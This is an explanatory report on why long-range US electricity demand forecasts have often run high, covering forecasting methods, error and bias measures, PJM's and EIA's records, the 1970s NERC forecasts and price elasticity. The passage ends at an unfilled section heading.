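# Why long-range electricity demand forecasts have tended to run high, and what corrects them

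## What is a long-range load forecast, and how is its error measured?

A long-range load forecast estimates how much electricity, or load, the customers of a utility, a region or a country will draw from the grid ten, twenty or thirty years from now. Utilities and their regulators use the forecast to decide which power plants and transmission lines to build, and customers usually pay for them even if demand turns out lower than forecast. From the mid-1970s to about 2020, most of the US forecasts that anyone later checked were too high, though some were too low. Forecasts made around 2021 missed the growth in demand from data centers.

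### Who forecasts, and for which decisions

Forecasts by utilities, the companies that serve customers, are the foundation of most regional and national forecasts, according to Giraldez, Mandelman and colleagues (2025) in *Long-Term Load and DER Forecasting*, a report for a nonprofit association of grid engineers. (DER stands for distributed energy resources, such as rooftop solar panels.) A utility includes its forecast in an integrated resource plan, a long-range plan for meeting expected load with power plants and savings programs, which it files with its regulator. Its finance department also needs a forecast, because rates depend on expected sales. The horizon, the time between a forecast's publication and the year it covers, is usually 10 to 30 years for power plants and transmission lines and 5 to 10 years for local distribution wires.

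In much of the country, a regional grid operator runs the transmission network and the wholesale market. PJM Interconnection serves 67 million customers in 13 states and the District of Columbia, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pa. power load growth forecast drops slightly* (2026). The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of Texas. Some operators add up their members' forecasts, but PJM makes its own and asks its members about large new customers.

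The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), one of two bodies that cover the whole country, oversees the reliability of the grid under federal law and publishes a ten-year outlook. Robb (2026) testified that the outlook is meant to inform industry, regulators and policymakers of coming risks. NERC compiles it from projections the industry sends, so if many utilities err in the same direction, the national total will too. The January 2026 edition uses projections from mid-2025, according to Power Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*.

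The other body is the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, which uses a computer model of the energy system to produce the Annual Energy Outlook. The foreword to the *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) describes the Outlook as analysis of alternative futures, "not a set of predictions". But it is fair to check the Outlook's main scenario, the Reference case, against what happened, because other forecasters build on EIA's numbers and the agency itself publishes a Retrospective that compares its past projections, including those for electricity sales, with outcomes.

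Load forecasts have long horizons because power infrastructure takes a long time to build. *Electricity Demand Growth and Forecasting in a Time of Change* (Tsuchida, Lam and colleagues, 2024), a report by the consultancy Brattle, gives two reasons why electricity needs more advance planning than most industries. The industry has historically had very little storage, so production has to match consumption at nearly every moment, and expansion is slow. A major transmission line or a nuclear plant can take ten years from proposal to service and then stay in use for decades. The report also notes that data centers' development cycles can be much shorter than utilities' planning cycles, so a planner may have to commit to a line before the customer has chosen a site.

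### Energy and peak demand

Forecasters estimate both energy and peak demand, and a forecast can be right about one but wrong about the other. Energy is the total electricity customers use over a period, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh) or larger units. It determines fuel use and sales revenue. Peak demand is the highest load in a season or year, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). It determines how much generating capacity the system needs. The load factor, which is average load divided by peak load, relates the two.

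The load factor can change substantially. In its January load forecast report, PJM (2026) projected that summer peak demand would rise from 156,373 MW in 2026 to 222,106 MW in 2036, or 3.6 percent a year, while energy would rise from 856,075 to 1,437,629 gigawatt-hours, or 5.3 percent a year. The load factor would therefore rise from about 62 percent to about 74 percent. Average load grows by roughly 66 GW, as much as the peak does, as one would expect if most of the new load comes from data centers running day and night. Applying the 2026 load factor to the 2036 energy forecast would give a 2036 peak of more than 260 GW.

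### Four ways to forecast

Extending a trend is the simplest method. The forecaster measures the past growth rate *g* and applies it for *n* more years:

load in year *n* = load today × (1 + *g*)^*n*

This method needs little data and almost no computing. It also leaves out the economy, prices, policy and weather, so a forecaster who relies on it will notice a change in growth only after it shows up in the historical data.

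Regression ties load to its causes. The forecaster collects years of data on load, income, prices and weather, and estimates how strongly load has moved with each. A common form is:

log(load) = *a* + *b* × log(income) + *c* × log(price) + *d* × (degree days)

Degree days add up how far temperatures depart from a comfortable baseline. The coefficient *c* is the price elasticity, the percentage change in demand that follows a one percent change in price. At an elasticity of −0.5, a 10 percent price increase lowers demand by about 5 percent. To forecast load, the analyst must insert future incomes and prices, which are themselves forecasts. Even a regression with perfect coefficients will overestimate load if the economic forecast it relies on was too optimistic.

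End-use models count equipment. For each kind of appliance, the forecaster multiplies the number of households by the share that own one and by the electricity each one uses in a year. If 90 percent of a million households have a refrigerator that uses 500 kilowatt-hours a year, those refrigerators use 450 gigawatt-hours. If new models use 400 kilowatt-hours, the total falls to 360 gigawatt-hours once every old refrigerator is replaced, even though just as many households own one. A trend line would pick up that drop late. End-use models need a lot of data, though, and they handle uses that have no category yet poorly. PJM's *2026 Long-Term Load Forecast Supplement* (2026) says in a footnote that the "miscellaneous" category was about a fifth of household use unrelated to weather in 1998 and is about half now, so for that half the model is closer to a trend line than to a count of appliances.

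Utilities forecast demand from very large customers project by project, because a data center or a semiconductor plant can draw as much power as a town, and a regression on household income can't predict its arrival. For each known project, the utility estimates the eventual size, the start date and how quickly it will reach full use, then adds the result to the forecast. This overstates demand if the project never arrives or if the economic part of the forecast already includes it. Giraldez and colleagues point out that most new projects on local distribution networks have to connect within five years, which leaves few known projects to include in the second half of a ten-year forecast.

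### How PJM puts the pieces together

Most large forecasters use more than one method. According to the supplement, PJM's 2026 forecast combines regression, end-use counts and a list of large customers in four steps.

PJM begins with separate models for homes, businesses and industry. Residential use is the number of customers times average use per customer. PJM bases the number of customers on a household forecast from the economic forecaster Moody's Analytics. Average use depends on appliance ownership and efficiency, with adjustments for household size and income. For businesses, PJM multiplies the electricity intensity of heating, cooling, lighting and other uses by an index of service employment, service output and working-age population. For industry, it uses output and electricity per unit of output. The appliance data come from the firm Itron, which derives them from EIA's Outlook,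 so an EIA error about refrigerators or heat pumps can affect PJM's forecast. The price of electricity is not in any of these equations and influences the forecast, if at all, through the efficiency projections.

PJM then uses the results in regressions that explain load, with 24 equations for each zone of its territory, one for each hour of the day. The regressions also include weather, weekdays and holidays. PJM adds trend terms where they help fit past data, but does not extend them into the future.

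PJM then runs the equations for each future year with the actual weather of each year from 1994 to 2024. It also shifts each of those 31 weather years by up to six days in either direction, so that a historic heat wave falls on a Tuesday in one run and a Sunday in another. This gives 31 × 13 = 403 simulations of each future year. The median peak is the base, or 50/50, forecast, and the 90th percentile is the 90/10 forecast, which planners use to study emergency conditions. PJM makes no explicit assumption about climate change.

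Where utilities supplied hourly records of existing data centers, PJM subtracts that load from the history, forecasts everything else, and then adds the total for existing and expected data centers. *Incorporating Data Center Loads in PJM Long-Term Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2026) uses an invented example to show how this avoids double counting. Data centers reach 550 MW in 2031, but a trend line through a history that still contained them would already include 240 MW of that load, so adding the full 550 MW would count 240 MW twice. For the same reason, PJM turned down several utilities' requests to add new industrial customers, whose growth the economic variables already covered. PJM also separates firm load, which has a signed service or construction commitment behind it, from requests without one, which it discounts.

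### Error, bias and accuracy

Once the forecast year has passed, the arithmetic is short. For a single forecast,

forecast error = (forecast − actual) / actual

so a positive error means that the forecast was too high. For a set of *n* forecasts with errors *e*₁ to *e*ₙ,

bias = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) / *n*

mean absolute percentage error = (|*e*₁| + |*e*₂| + … + |*e*ₙ|) / *n*

Bias is the average of the signed errors, so errors in opposite directions cancel. The mean absolute percentage error ignores the signs and gives the typical size of a miss. Four forecasts with errors of +20, −20, +15 and −15 percent have zero bias but a mean absolute percentage error of 17.5 percent. Four others, with errors of +4, +5, +5 and +6 percent, have a bias and a mean absolute percentage error of 5 percent. A planner should prefer the second set, because its misses are smaller and subtracting about 5 percent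 would remove most of the error. Opposite errors in different places also don't cancel in practice, because a surplus power plant in Ohio does not relieve a shortage in Texas.

The number of forecasts in a sample can also be misleading. Forecasters publish a new edition, or vintage, every year or two, and neighboring vintages share most of their assumptions. In its Retrospective 2025, EIA lists slow growth after the 2008 financial crisis among the reasons energy demand fell short of its projections. Several vintages published before the crisis did not include it, so their errors are closer to one mistake than to several independent ones.

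Long-range errors are large mainly because growth compounds. Suppose a utility with a peak load of 10,000 MW forecasts growth of 3 percent a year, but the load grows by only 2 percent a year.

| Years ahead | Forecast peak (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Forecast error | Forecast growth relative to actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13,439 | 12,190 | +10% | 1.57 times |
| 20 | 18,061 | 14,859 | +22% | 1.66 times |

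An error of one percentage point in annual growth is small in any single year, but after ten years it amounts to about 1,250 MW, the output of a large nuclear reactor. The last column matters most to whoever pays for construction. New plants serve growth (and replace old plants), so a forecast that is 10 percent too high in its level calls for 57 percent more new capacity than growth required. Short-range forecasts don't build up error over years in this way. Smith and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, give PJM's average error in its operational forecasts for June 2026 as 1.63 percent over all hours and 2.09 percent at the daily peak, but that accuracy is not evidence about forecasts for 2036.

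### Weather, ranges and revisions

A hot summer can make a forecast that was too high look too low. Suppose a utility forecast a peak of 10,000 MW for typical weather, and a heat wave pushed the actual peak to 10,600 MW. The raw error is −5.7 percent, so the forecast looks too low. But if the peak would have been 9,800 MW in typical weather, the forecast was 2 percent too high. Adjusting the actual peak from 10,600 to 9,800 MW is called weather normalization. The analyst estimates how load responds to temperature, then recalculates the load using either one constructed "normal" year of weather or, as PJM does, simulations based on many historical years, taking the median result. Giraldez and colleagues consider simulation the more advanced method, partly because normal weather does not necessarily produce normal load.

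The adjusted figure comes from a model, often the forecaster's own, and it corrects only for weather, so it still includes the effects of a recession. Forecast and actual loads also need to be adjusted on the same basis. In June 2026, after PJM had reviewed its data center forecasts, the Maryland People's Counsel, or MPC (2026), which represents the state's utility customers, asked PJM whether the actual large loads for 2025 were normalized on the same basis as the forecast ones.

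Ranges need a different test, calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a forecaster publishes twenty independent ranges and gives each an 80 percent chance of containing the outcome, about sixteen should contain it. If only eight do, the ranges were too narrow. Calibration is not enough by itself, because a forecaster can achieve it with ranges too wide to be useful for planning. A range with a stated probability is called a prediction interval. PJM's 90/10 forecast is not a prediction interval for load in 2036, because its 403 simulations differ in weather but share one economic forecast, one electric vehicle forecast and one set of data centers. EIA's scenarios have no stated probabilities, so nobody can test them for calibration.

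A forecast's error is its difference from the actual outcome, so a revision, which is the difference between two forecasts, doesn't show that the older one was wrong. In January 2026 PJM lowered its forecast of the 2028 summer peak by 4,414 MW, or 2.6 percent, from roughly 170 GW to roughly 165 GW. Whether the older forecast was too high won't be known until after that summer. If the peak turns out to be 172 GW, both forecasts were too low and the revision increased the error. A revision can also have several causes. PJM cut its summer 2026 forecast by 1.6 percent, and the American Public Power Association reported that large loads accounted for 0.7 percentage points of the cut, the economic outlook for 0.5 and electric vehicles for 0.1. Although the January forecast was lower than the previous one through 2032, it showed faster growth over the decade, at 3.6 percent a year instead of 3.1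 percent, according to Utility Dive.

A long run of revisions in one direction is stronger evidence of bias. A forecaster who used all the available information each year would revise upward about as often as downward, because only new information would change the forecast. If the forecast for a given year falls in one edition after another, the forecaster has probably been slow to accept what earlier data already showed.

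## How large have the errors been, and have they always run high?

Growth in US electricity use slowed in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, a report from the consultancy Grid Strategies, give the average annual rates:

| 1950s | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s | 2021–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
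| 8.5% | 7.4% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

Electricity use would double in less than nine years at the 1950s growth rate, but would take about 350 years at the 2010s rate. Anyone who assumed that each decade's growth rate would match the previous decade's would have forecast too high six times in a row. By the end of each decade, the forecast would have been too high by about 11 percent in the 1960s, 35 percent in the 1970s, 12 percent in the 1980s, 6 percent in the 1990s, 17 percent in the 2000s and 6 percent in the 2010s. In the early 2020s, the same method would have forecast too low. Professional forecasters have more information than the last decade's growth, but their errors follow a similar pattern, with an important exception in the 1990s.

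### EIA's record on electricity sales

EIA has the longest consistent record. Its *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares the Reference cases of the editions from 1994 to 2022 with actual electricity sales through 2021. The average absolute error was 7.4 percent, and 70.5 percent of the forecasts were too high. Both figures combine short- and long-range forecasts, though. They include forecasts published in 2020 for 2021 along with ones published in 2002 for 2020, which are much harder to get right.

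Comparing forecasts at a single horizon avoids the problem. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2008 Retrospective Review* adds the editions of the 1980s and early 1990s. Between them, the two reviews contain 25 editions, published from 1985 to 2011, that forecast sales ten years after their own date. Their errors, grouped by edition, were:

| Editions | Number | Average error | Range of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
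| 1985–1993 | 7 | −0.1% | −3.2% to +2.5% |
| 1994–1997 | 4 | −7.1% | −10.3% to −3.1% |
| 1998–2000 | 3 | +3.6% | +1.1% to +5.5% |
| 2001–2007 | 7 | +16.6% | +12.3% to +18.9% |
| 2008–2011 | 4 | +8.2% | +5.6% to +9.8% |
| All | 25 | +5.2% | −10.3% to +18.9% |

EIA's ten-year forecasts were about 5 percent too high on average, with a mean absolute error of 8 percent, and 18 of the 25 overestimated sales. Neighboring editions had such similar errors that the table is closer to five independent observations than to 25, and the forecasts in one of those five groups were clearly too low. The 1980s editions were very accurate. In 1985, EIA forecast sales of 3,026 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million megawatt-hours each) for 1995, and actual sales were 3,013.

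The largest errors came at longer horizons. The 2002 edition forecast sales of 4,916 TWh in 2020, which was 32 percent above the actual 3,718 TWh. The pandemic explains little of this, because the same edition's forecast for 2019 was already 29 percent too high. The recession of 2007 to 2009 does not explain all of it either. The edition's error rose from 5 percent in 2007 to 14 percent in 2009, but then doubled over the next ten years, while the economy was growing.

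Assessments of EIA's forecasts have also depended on when they were made. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Forecast Evaluation* (2005) found an average absolute error of 2.4 percent for electricity sales. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review, 2014* found 4.9 percent, with 53.8 percent of forecasts too high, and the 2022 review found 7.4 percent. The three figures are not strictly comparable, since the 2005 review included the accurate editions of the 1980s and the 2022 review did not. But some editions were too low for earlier years and too high for later ones. The 1996 edition was 8 percent too low for 2007 and 4 percent too high for 2015. Someone checking EIA's record in 2008 could reasonably have concluded that its forecasts tended to be too low.

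### Why the academic audits found a low bias

Some academics who checked EIA's forecasts in the 2000s did conclude that. They mostly studied forecasts of total energy, of which electricity is only one part, and they finished before the electricity forecasts that overshot most could be compared with actual demand.

O'Neill and Desai (2003), in *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption*, studied the editions from 1982 to 2002 and found that EIA tended to underestimate total energy use. The average error was about 2 percent at horizons under ten years and about 4 percent at 10 to 13 years. They divided each error into three parts: a wrong starting value, a wrong trend, and ordinary year-to-year variation, which a long-range model does not try to predict. The low bias came from the trend. Variation alone accounted for about one percentage point, which is roughly the smallest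 error any such forecast could achieve.

More importantly, they found that the small errors in total energy use came from two large errors in opposite directions. Energy use equals gross domestic product (GDP) multiplied by energy intensity, the energy used per dollar of GDP. At horizons of ten years or more, EIA's GDP forecasts were over 15 percent too high and its intensity forecasts over 15 percent too low. Such errors nearly cancel, because 1.15 × 0.85 is about 0.98, a miss of only 2 percent. Correcting only the GDP forecast would therefore have made the energy forecast worse.

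Winebrake and Sakva (2006), in *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts*, found the same thing across sectors. In five-year forecasts made between 1982 and 1998, the average error for total energy was 0.1 percent, but the forecasts averaged 5.9 percent too high for industrial use and 4.5 percent too low for transportation. Neither pair found that EIA's forecasts had improved over time.

In *Understanding Errors in EIA Projections of Energy Demand*, Fischer, Herrnstadt and Morgenstern (2008) removed the effect of wrong assumptions about GDP, oil prices and weather, and still found that EIA underestimated total energy demand one to five years ahead by about 2 percent on average. Residential electricity was among the individual categories with a significant bias.

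The errors did not keep cancelling out. In EIA's 2022 review, 61 percent of the GDP growth projections and 96 percent of the intensity projections were too high. Because both errors now usually ran in the same direction, 81 percent of the projections of total energy were too high. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) describes total energy use as relatively flat since the mid-2000s, below what successive editions had projected. The low bias that the audits measured was real, but it was limited to a particular set of years and was partly due to luck.

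### France and the world

The foreign cases cover longer horizons, and some of their errors are larger. From 1964 to 1979, PEON, a French official commission on nuclear power, published forecasts of national electricity use. *Nuclear Power*, by Global Chance, a French group critical of the industry, compares these forecasts with actual use. PEON's rule of thumb was that consumption doubles every ten years. Using this rule in 1964, it forecast 103 TWh for 1965, close to the actual 102, and 410 TWh for 1985, when actual use was 303.

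The 1973 PEON report that launched France's large reactor program forecast electricity use of 750 TWh in 2000, which was 74 percent above the actual figure of about 430 TWh. PEON lowered its forecasts after the oil crisis, but slowly. In 1976 it still expected 365 TWh for 1985, which was 20 percent too high only nine years ahead. In 1979 it gave a range of 530 to 700 TWh for 2000, and even the low end was 23 percent too high.

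In 1956 the United Nations forecast that world electricity demand would grow from about 1,000 TWh in 1952 to 5,000 TWh in 1975 and 19,000 TWh in 2000, according to Bloomberg News' *Over-Estimating the Short Term and Under-Estimating the Long Term* (2021). The forecast for 1975 was 7 percent too low, and the one for 2000 was almost 49 percent too high. The UN had assumed growth of about 5.5 percent a year from 1975 to 2000, but actual growth was about 3.5 percent.

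The next table puts these forecasts beside some of EIA's. The actual figures for the world are approximate, worked back from the reported percentages.

| Forecaster | Vintage | Year forecast | Horizon (years) | Forecast (TWh) | Actual (TWh) | Error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, world | 1956 | 1975 | 19 | 5,000 | 5,400 | −7% | Bloomberg News |
| United Nations, world | 1956 | 2000 | 44 | 19,000 | 12,800 | +49% | Bloomberg News |
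| PEON, France | 1964 | 1975 | 11 | 205 | 181 | +13% | Global Chance |
| PEON, France | 1964 | 1985 | 21 | 410 | 303 | +35% | Global Chance |
| PEON, France | 1973 | 1985 | 12 | 400 | 303 | +32% | Global Chance |
| PEON, France | 1973 | 2000 | 27 | 750 | 430 | +74% | Global Chance |
| EIA, US sales | 1985 | 1995 | 10 | 3,026 | 3,013 | +0.4% | EIA |
| EIA, US sales | 1995 | 2005 | 10 | 3,285 | 3,661 | −10% | EIA |
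| EIA, US sales | 2005 | 2015 | 10 | 4,430 | 3,725 | +19% | EIA |
| EIA, US sales | 2002 | 2020 | 18 | 4,916 | 3,718 | +32% | EIA |
| EIA, US sales | 2011 | 2021 | 10 | 4,008 | 3,795 | +6% | EIA |

EIA's rows are the better guide to typical errors because they come from a complete series. The French and UN rows show only how large an error can get. Writers pick out old forecasts because they are striking, and Global Chance was arguing that France had built too many reactors.

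### PJM's falling forecasts after 2006

For PJM, most of the available figures are revisions, not errors. In August 2006 a heat wave pushed PJM's load to 165,103 MW. In typical weather that summer's peak would have been 152,410 MW, PJM calculated. (Both figures include utilities that joined PJM later.)

In January 2009, during the recession, PJM (2009) cut its forecast of that summer's peak load by 5,979 MW, or 4.3 percent, from the forecast it had made a year earlier. It cut the forecast for 2014 by only 1.4 percent and the one for 2019 by 2.2 percent, so it expected load to return most of the way to its previously forecast path after the recession. It expected the summer peak to grow by 1.7 percent a year, from 134,428 MW in 2009 to 158,617 MW in 2019.

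That growth didn't come. According to PJM's *Load Forecasting Model Whitepaper* (2016), each new forecast for a given year tended to be lower than the last, and the forecasts stayed too high even after the economic outlook had settled. PJM postponed or canceled transmission projects it had already approved. By December 2014 its staff were looking for a stopgap. PJM (2014) traced part of the "over-forecast issue" to the model's estimates for the most recent years, which were higher than actual load, so every forecast started too high. The staff proposed adding a term to the equations to absorb the excess for 2013 and 2014. A year later, a redesigned model produced a forecast for summer 2018 that was 2.6 percent below the official one, according to PJM (2015).

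PJM's 2009 forecast was clearly too high, but the size of the error is uncertain because PJM's territory later grew, so the actual 2019 peak can't be compared directly with the forecast. The forecast growth of 1.7 percent a year would have added up to 18 percent in a decade, enough to push even a mild summer's peak past the 2006 record. Yet PJM still listed 2006 as the record year in its review of 2025, at 165 GW for the enlarged territory.

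Other US forecasters also overestimated demand. In 2018 Utility Dive reported that the Rocky Mountain Institute, a research group that promotes clean energy, estimated that US load forecasts had been too high by about 1 percent for each year they looked ahead, or 10 percent after a decade. That is within the range of EIA's errors in those years, and a Berkeley Lab study of twelve utilities also found that most forecasts were too high. By 2018 the planners had adjusted their forecasts. PJM expected its peak to grow by only 0.3 to 0.4 percent a year, and the grid operators of New York and New England expected theirs to shrink slightly.

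### When forecasts ran low

The EIA editions of 1994 to 1997 are the best-documented low forecasts in the US record. The 1995 edition underestimated 2005 sales by 376 TWh, more than France used in 1990.

In the 1990s, "NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball", an article in the trade magazine Public Utilities Fortnightly, made the same charge, that NERC had consistently underestimated the growth of US demand. A reader's reply in the magazine's *Letters to the Editor* disputed the evidence, a graph of forecast growth against actual growth. The letter gave two reasons why a sound forecast could look too low. NERC's forecasts assumed average temperatures at the peak, while the actual peaks reflected whatever weather came. The forecasts also left out interruptible load, which is demand from customers who pay less in return for being cut off when power is short. Utilities serve those customers the rest of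 the time, so their use appears in the actual figures.

Both objections are sound for peak demand but much weaker for annual sales, because one hot afternoon hardly changes a year's total and utilities seldom interrupt anyone for long. EIA's mid-decade sales forecasts still ran low. This doesn't prove the charge against NERC, which compiled its figures from utilities, not EIA, but it makes a low bias in that period more plausible than the letter allowed.

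The low forecasts of the early 2020s can't yet be checked over long horizons. *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand* (Behr, 2026) reports that in 2021 PJM projected its summer peak would grow by 0.3 percent a year for ten years, and that its 2026 forecast puts growth at 3.6 percent a year. Over a decade, the first rate adds 3 percent to the peak and the second adds 42 percent. This large revision doesn't yet show that the 2021 forecast was wrong. National electricity use grew by 0.9 percent a year from 2021 to 2024, which is some early evidence that the old forecasts were too low. EIA's 2021 edition was also 3 percent too low for 2021, though mostly because sales recovered from the pandemic faster than EIA expected.

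National forecasts changed just as abruptly. Utilities and grid operators file forecasts with federal energy regulators, and Grid Strategies adds up the growth in summer peak demand that they expect over five years:

| Year of filing | Expected five-year growth in US summer peak |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 GW |
| 2023 | 38 GW |
| 2024 | 64 GW |
| 2025 | 166 GW |

These increases are revisions too. Wilson and colleagues think the data center part of the 2025 total is probably about 25 GW too large. Wilson (2026) repeated the same totals in February in *Increasing the Certainty and Transparency of Load Forecasts*, and in April the 2025 edition was still the latest listed in Grid Strategies' *Load Growth Forecast Reports*.

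### Do forecasts lag turning points?

Forecasts may miss in both directions because forecasters mostly expect recent growth to continue. Their forecasts would then be too high when growth slows and too low when it speeds up. O'Neill and Desai note that demographers call this slowness to take in new information "assumption drag".

The explanation can be tested by comparing the growth rate before the forecast, the rate the forecaster expected and the rate that followed. The last column gives the error a forecaster would have made by extending the earlier rate.

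| Forecast | Growth before | Growth expected | Growth that followed | Forecast error | Error from extending the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEON 1973, for 2000 | 6.9% | 5.8% | 3.8% | +74% | +139% |
| EIA 1995, for 2005 | 2.6% | 1.0% | 2.0% | −10% | +7% |
| EIA 2005, for 2015 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% | +19% | +17% |
| EIA 2011, for 2021 | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.1% | +6% | +10% |

EIA's 2005 edition is the clearest case of lag. EIA expected almost exactly the growth of the previous decade, but growth then nearly stopped. The French forecast, the 2011 edition and the UN forecast fit a milder version, in which forecasters expect a slowdown but underestimate it. The UN forecast had growth falling from about 7 percent a year before 1975 to 5.5 percent afterward, but it actually fell to 3.5 percent. PJM's 2021 forecast seems to show the same lag when growth sped up.

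The 1995 edition doesn't fit the lag explanation and shows that forecasters can also overreact. Growth slowed from 2.6 to 2.0 percent a year, so a lagging forecast should have run high. EIA's ran low because the agency expected a much sharper slowdown. Sales had grown by 1.8 percent a year from 1990 to 1993, well above the 1.0 percent that EIA projected, which weakens the argument that EIA mistook the slump between 1991 and 1992, when sales barely rose, for a trend.

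Lag is therefore common but not universal, and the evidence for it comes from few independent cases: the slowdown of the 1970s, the one after 2005 and the unfinished upturn of the 2020s. If the +5 percent bias in EIA's ten-year forecasts came mainly from underestimating a slowdown that lasted sixty years, it is a poor guide to the error in forecasts made after the slowdown ended, and a planner who subtracted 5 percent from PJM's 2021 forecast would probably have made it worse.

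The tendency of forecasts to lag behind changes in growth doesn't predict which way the newest ones will miss, because they don't extend recent growth. The utilities and grid operators in the 2025 total expected electricity use to grow by 5.7 percent a year through 2030, compared with 0.9 percent a year from 2021 to 2024. Over half of the increase they expected in peak demand came from data centers, most of which were not yet drawing any power.

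## Could forecasters in the 1970s have seen the slowdown coming?

The utilities that overestimated demand in the 1970s published new forecasts every year, which left an unusually full record of how they adjusted. NERC, which utilities formed after the blackouts of 1965, has published their combined ten-year forecasts since 1974, and for about a decade each edition was lower than the one before. On a single chart, each forecast starts near that year's demand and climbs above the path demand later took, so the lines spread out in what economists call the NERC fan. Forecasters could hardly have predicted the oil embargo of 1973, but by the late 1970s they had enough evidence to forecast much slower growth than they did.

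### The NERC fan

NREL's *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, a 1994 brief from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, gives the average annual growth that utilities projected for the following ten years:

| Vintage | Projected growth | Vintage | Projected growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% | 1985 | 2.2% |
| 1978 | 5.2% | 1986 | 2.2% |
| 1979 | 4.7% | 1987 | 2.1% |
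| 1980 | 4.0% | 1988 | 2.0% |
| 1981 | 3.4% | 1989 | 1.9% |
| 1982 | 3.0% | 1990 | 2.0% |
| 1983 | 2.8% | 1991 | 2.0% |
| 1984 | 2.5% | 1992 | 2.0% |

Utilities cut the projection eight years in a row, from 1978 to 1985. If raises and cuts had been equally likely, as they should be for an unbiased forecaster, the chance of eight straight cuts would have been 1 in 256. The full run was longer. The Office of Technology Assessment (1984), in *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, found that the utilities' estimates of future peak demand had dropped every year since 1974. (The Office, or OTA, was a research agency of the US Congress.)

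The 1980 forecast of 4.0 percent annual growth would have raised demand by 48 percent by 1990. Hudson's *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* (1993) reports that sales grew by 2.58 percent a year, which comes to 29 percent over the decade, so the forecast was about 15 percent too high. The 1977 forecast was further off. Demand grew by about 2.6 percent a year both from 1973 to 1982 and during the 1980s. If it also grew at that rate from 1977 to 1987, the 1977 forecast was roughly 35 percent too high after ten years.

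Utilities built less than they had planned, but still too much. OTA reports that their average reserve margin, the excess of generating capacity over peak demand, rose from about 21 percent in 1973 to 33 percent in 1982. It rose even though utilities canceled more than 100 nuclear units between 1972 and 1983, including several in Washington State.

Before 1973, energy forecasters had predicted too little growth. *OIES Review of Long Term Energy Demand* (Barnes, 1992) describes years in which each new forecast was higher than the last and actual growth still exceeded it, because forecasters were not bold enough to accept that such growth could continue. A utility planner in 1974 may well have learned from that experience to distrust low forecasts.

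### What would a simple model have forecast?

A competent forecaster can still make a large error, because the outcome may have been unpredictable. One way to check is to run a standard model on the data available at the time. If the model's error is just as large, the forecaster's error is excusable.

Nelson and Peck (1985) looked back at NERC's forecasts in *The NERC Fan*. In *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989) did so again and asked whether forecasters should have predicted the slowdown better. They compared the published forecasts with benchmarks from simple models that represented well-established techniques. They described their answers as partial, and also discussed decision analysis, a way of choosing among plans when the forecast is uncertain.

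The simplest benchmark is a trend line. Electricity sales grew by 4.17 percent a year in the 1970s, by Hudson's figures. Extending that rate from 1980 would have produced a forecast for 1990 that was 17 percent too high. The utilities' combined forecast was barely more accurate, at about 15 percent too high.

Most utilities in the early 1970s relied on simple trend lines to forecast demand, according to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Large utilities later moved to regression and end-use models. *Analysis of Electric Utility Load Forecasting* (1983), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that many small utilities still extended trends and that most utilities did not factor conservation into their forecasts.

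### Why demand responds slowly to price

A model that included price would have given forecasters more information, because the price of electricity had stopped falling and begun to rise. After inflation, the average price fell from 9.7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1960 to 8.0 cents in 1967, or about 2.7 percent a year, according to EIA's *Average Retail Prices of Electricity, Selected Years, 1960-2011*. From 1970 to 1982 it rose by about 4 percent a year, or 60 percent in total, according to OTA.

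Customers can't respond to such a rise all at once. They can turn down a thermostat immediately, but most of the savings come when they replace furnaces, refrigerators and buildings with more efficient ones, as *Slowing the Growth of Energy Consumption*, a chapter of a National Research Council study, explains. The partial-adjustment equation describes this delay by making this year's demand depend partly on last year's:

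log(*D*ₜ) = *a* + *b* × log(*P*ₜ) + *c* × log(*Y*ₜ) + *k* × log(*D*ₜ₋₁)

Here *D* is demand, *P* is price, *Y* is income and *t* is the year. The coefficient *b* is the short-run price elasticity, the response in the first year. The coefficient *k* is the part of demand carried over from the year before, which reflects all the equipment that customers have not yet replaced. If price and income then stay constant, demand eventually settles, so that *D*ₜ equals *D*ₜ₋₁. Moving the *k* term to the left side and dividing by 1 − *k* gives the full response:

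long-run price elasticity = *b* / (1 − *k*)

With a short-run elasticity of −0.1 and *k* = 0.9, the long-run elasticity is −0.1 / 0.1 = −1.0, ten times the first-year response. Suppose the price rises by 20 percent and stays there. Compared with what it would have been at the old price, demand falls as follows:

| Year after the price rise | Reduction in demand |
|---|---|
| 1st | 1.8% |
| 5th | 7.2% |
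| 10th | 11.2% |
| 20th | 14.8% |
| Eventually | 16.7% |

A forecaster who looks only at the first year sees demand drop by about 2 percent, which is easy to blame on a mild summer or a recession. Most of the effect of the higher price comes later, after the forecaster has concluded that price hardly affects demand.

These coefficients are close to estimates that economists had already published. Asbury's May 1974 review at Argonne National Laboratory, *The Econometric Approach to Electricity Supply and Demand*, describes a model of household demand by Mount and colleagues with a first-year price elasticity of −0.14, a carryover of 0.89 and a long-run elasticity of about −1.3. Half of the response to a price change took about seven years. Other studies in the review put the long-run elasticity between about −0.9 and −1.25.

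### Did fast growth come from rising incomes or falling prices?

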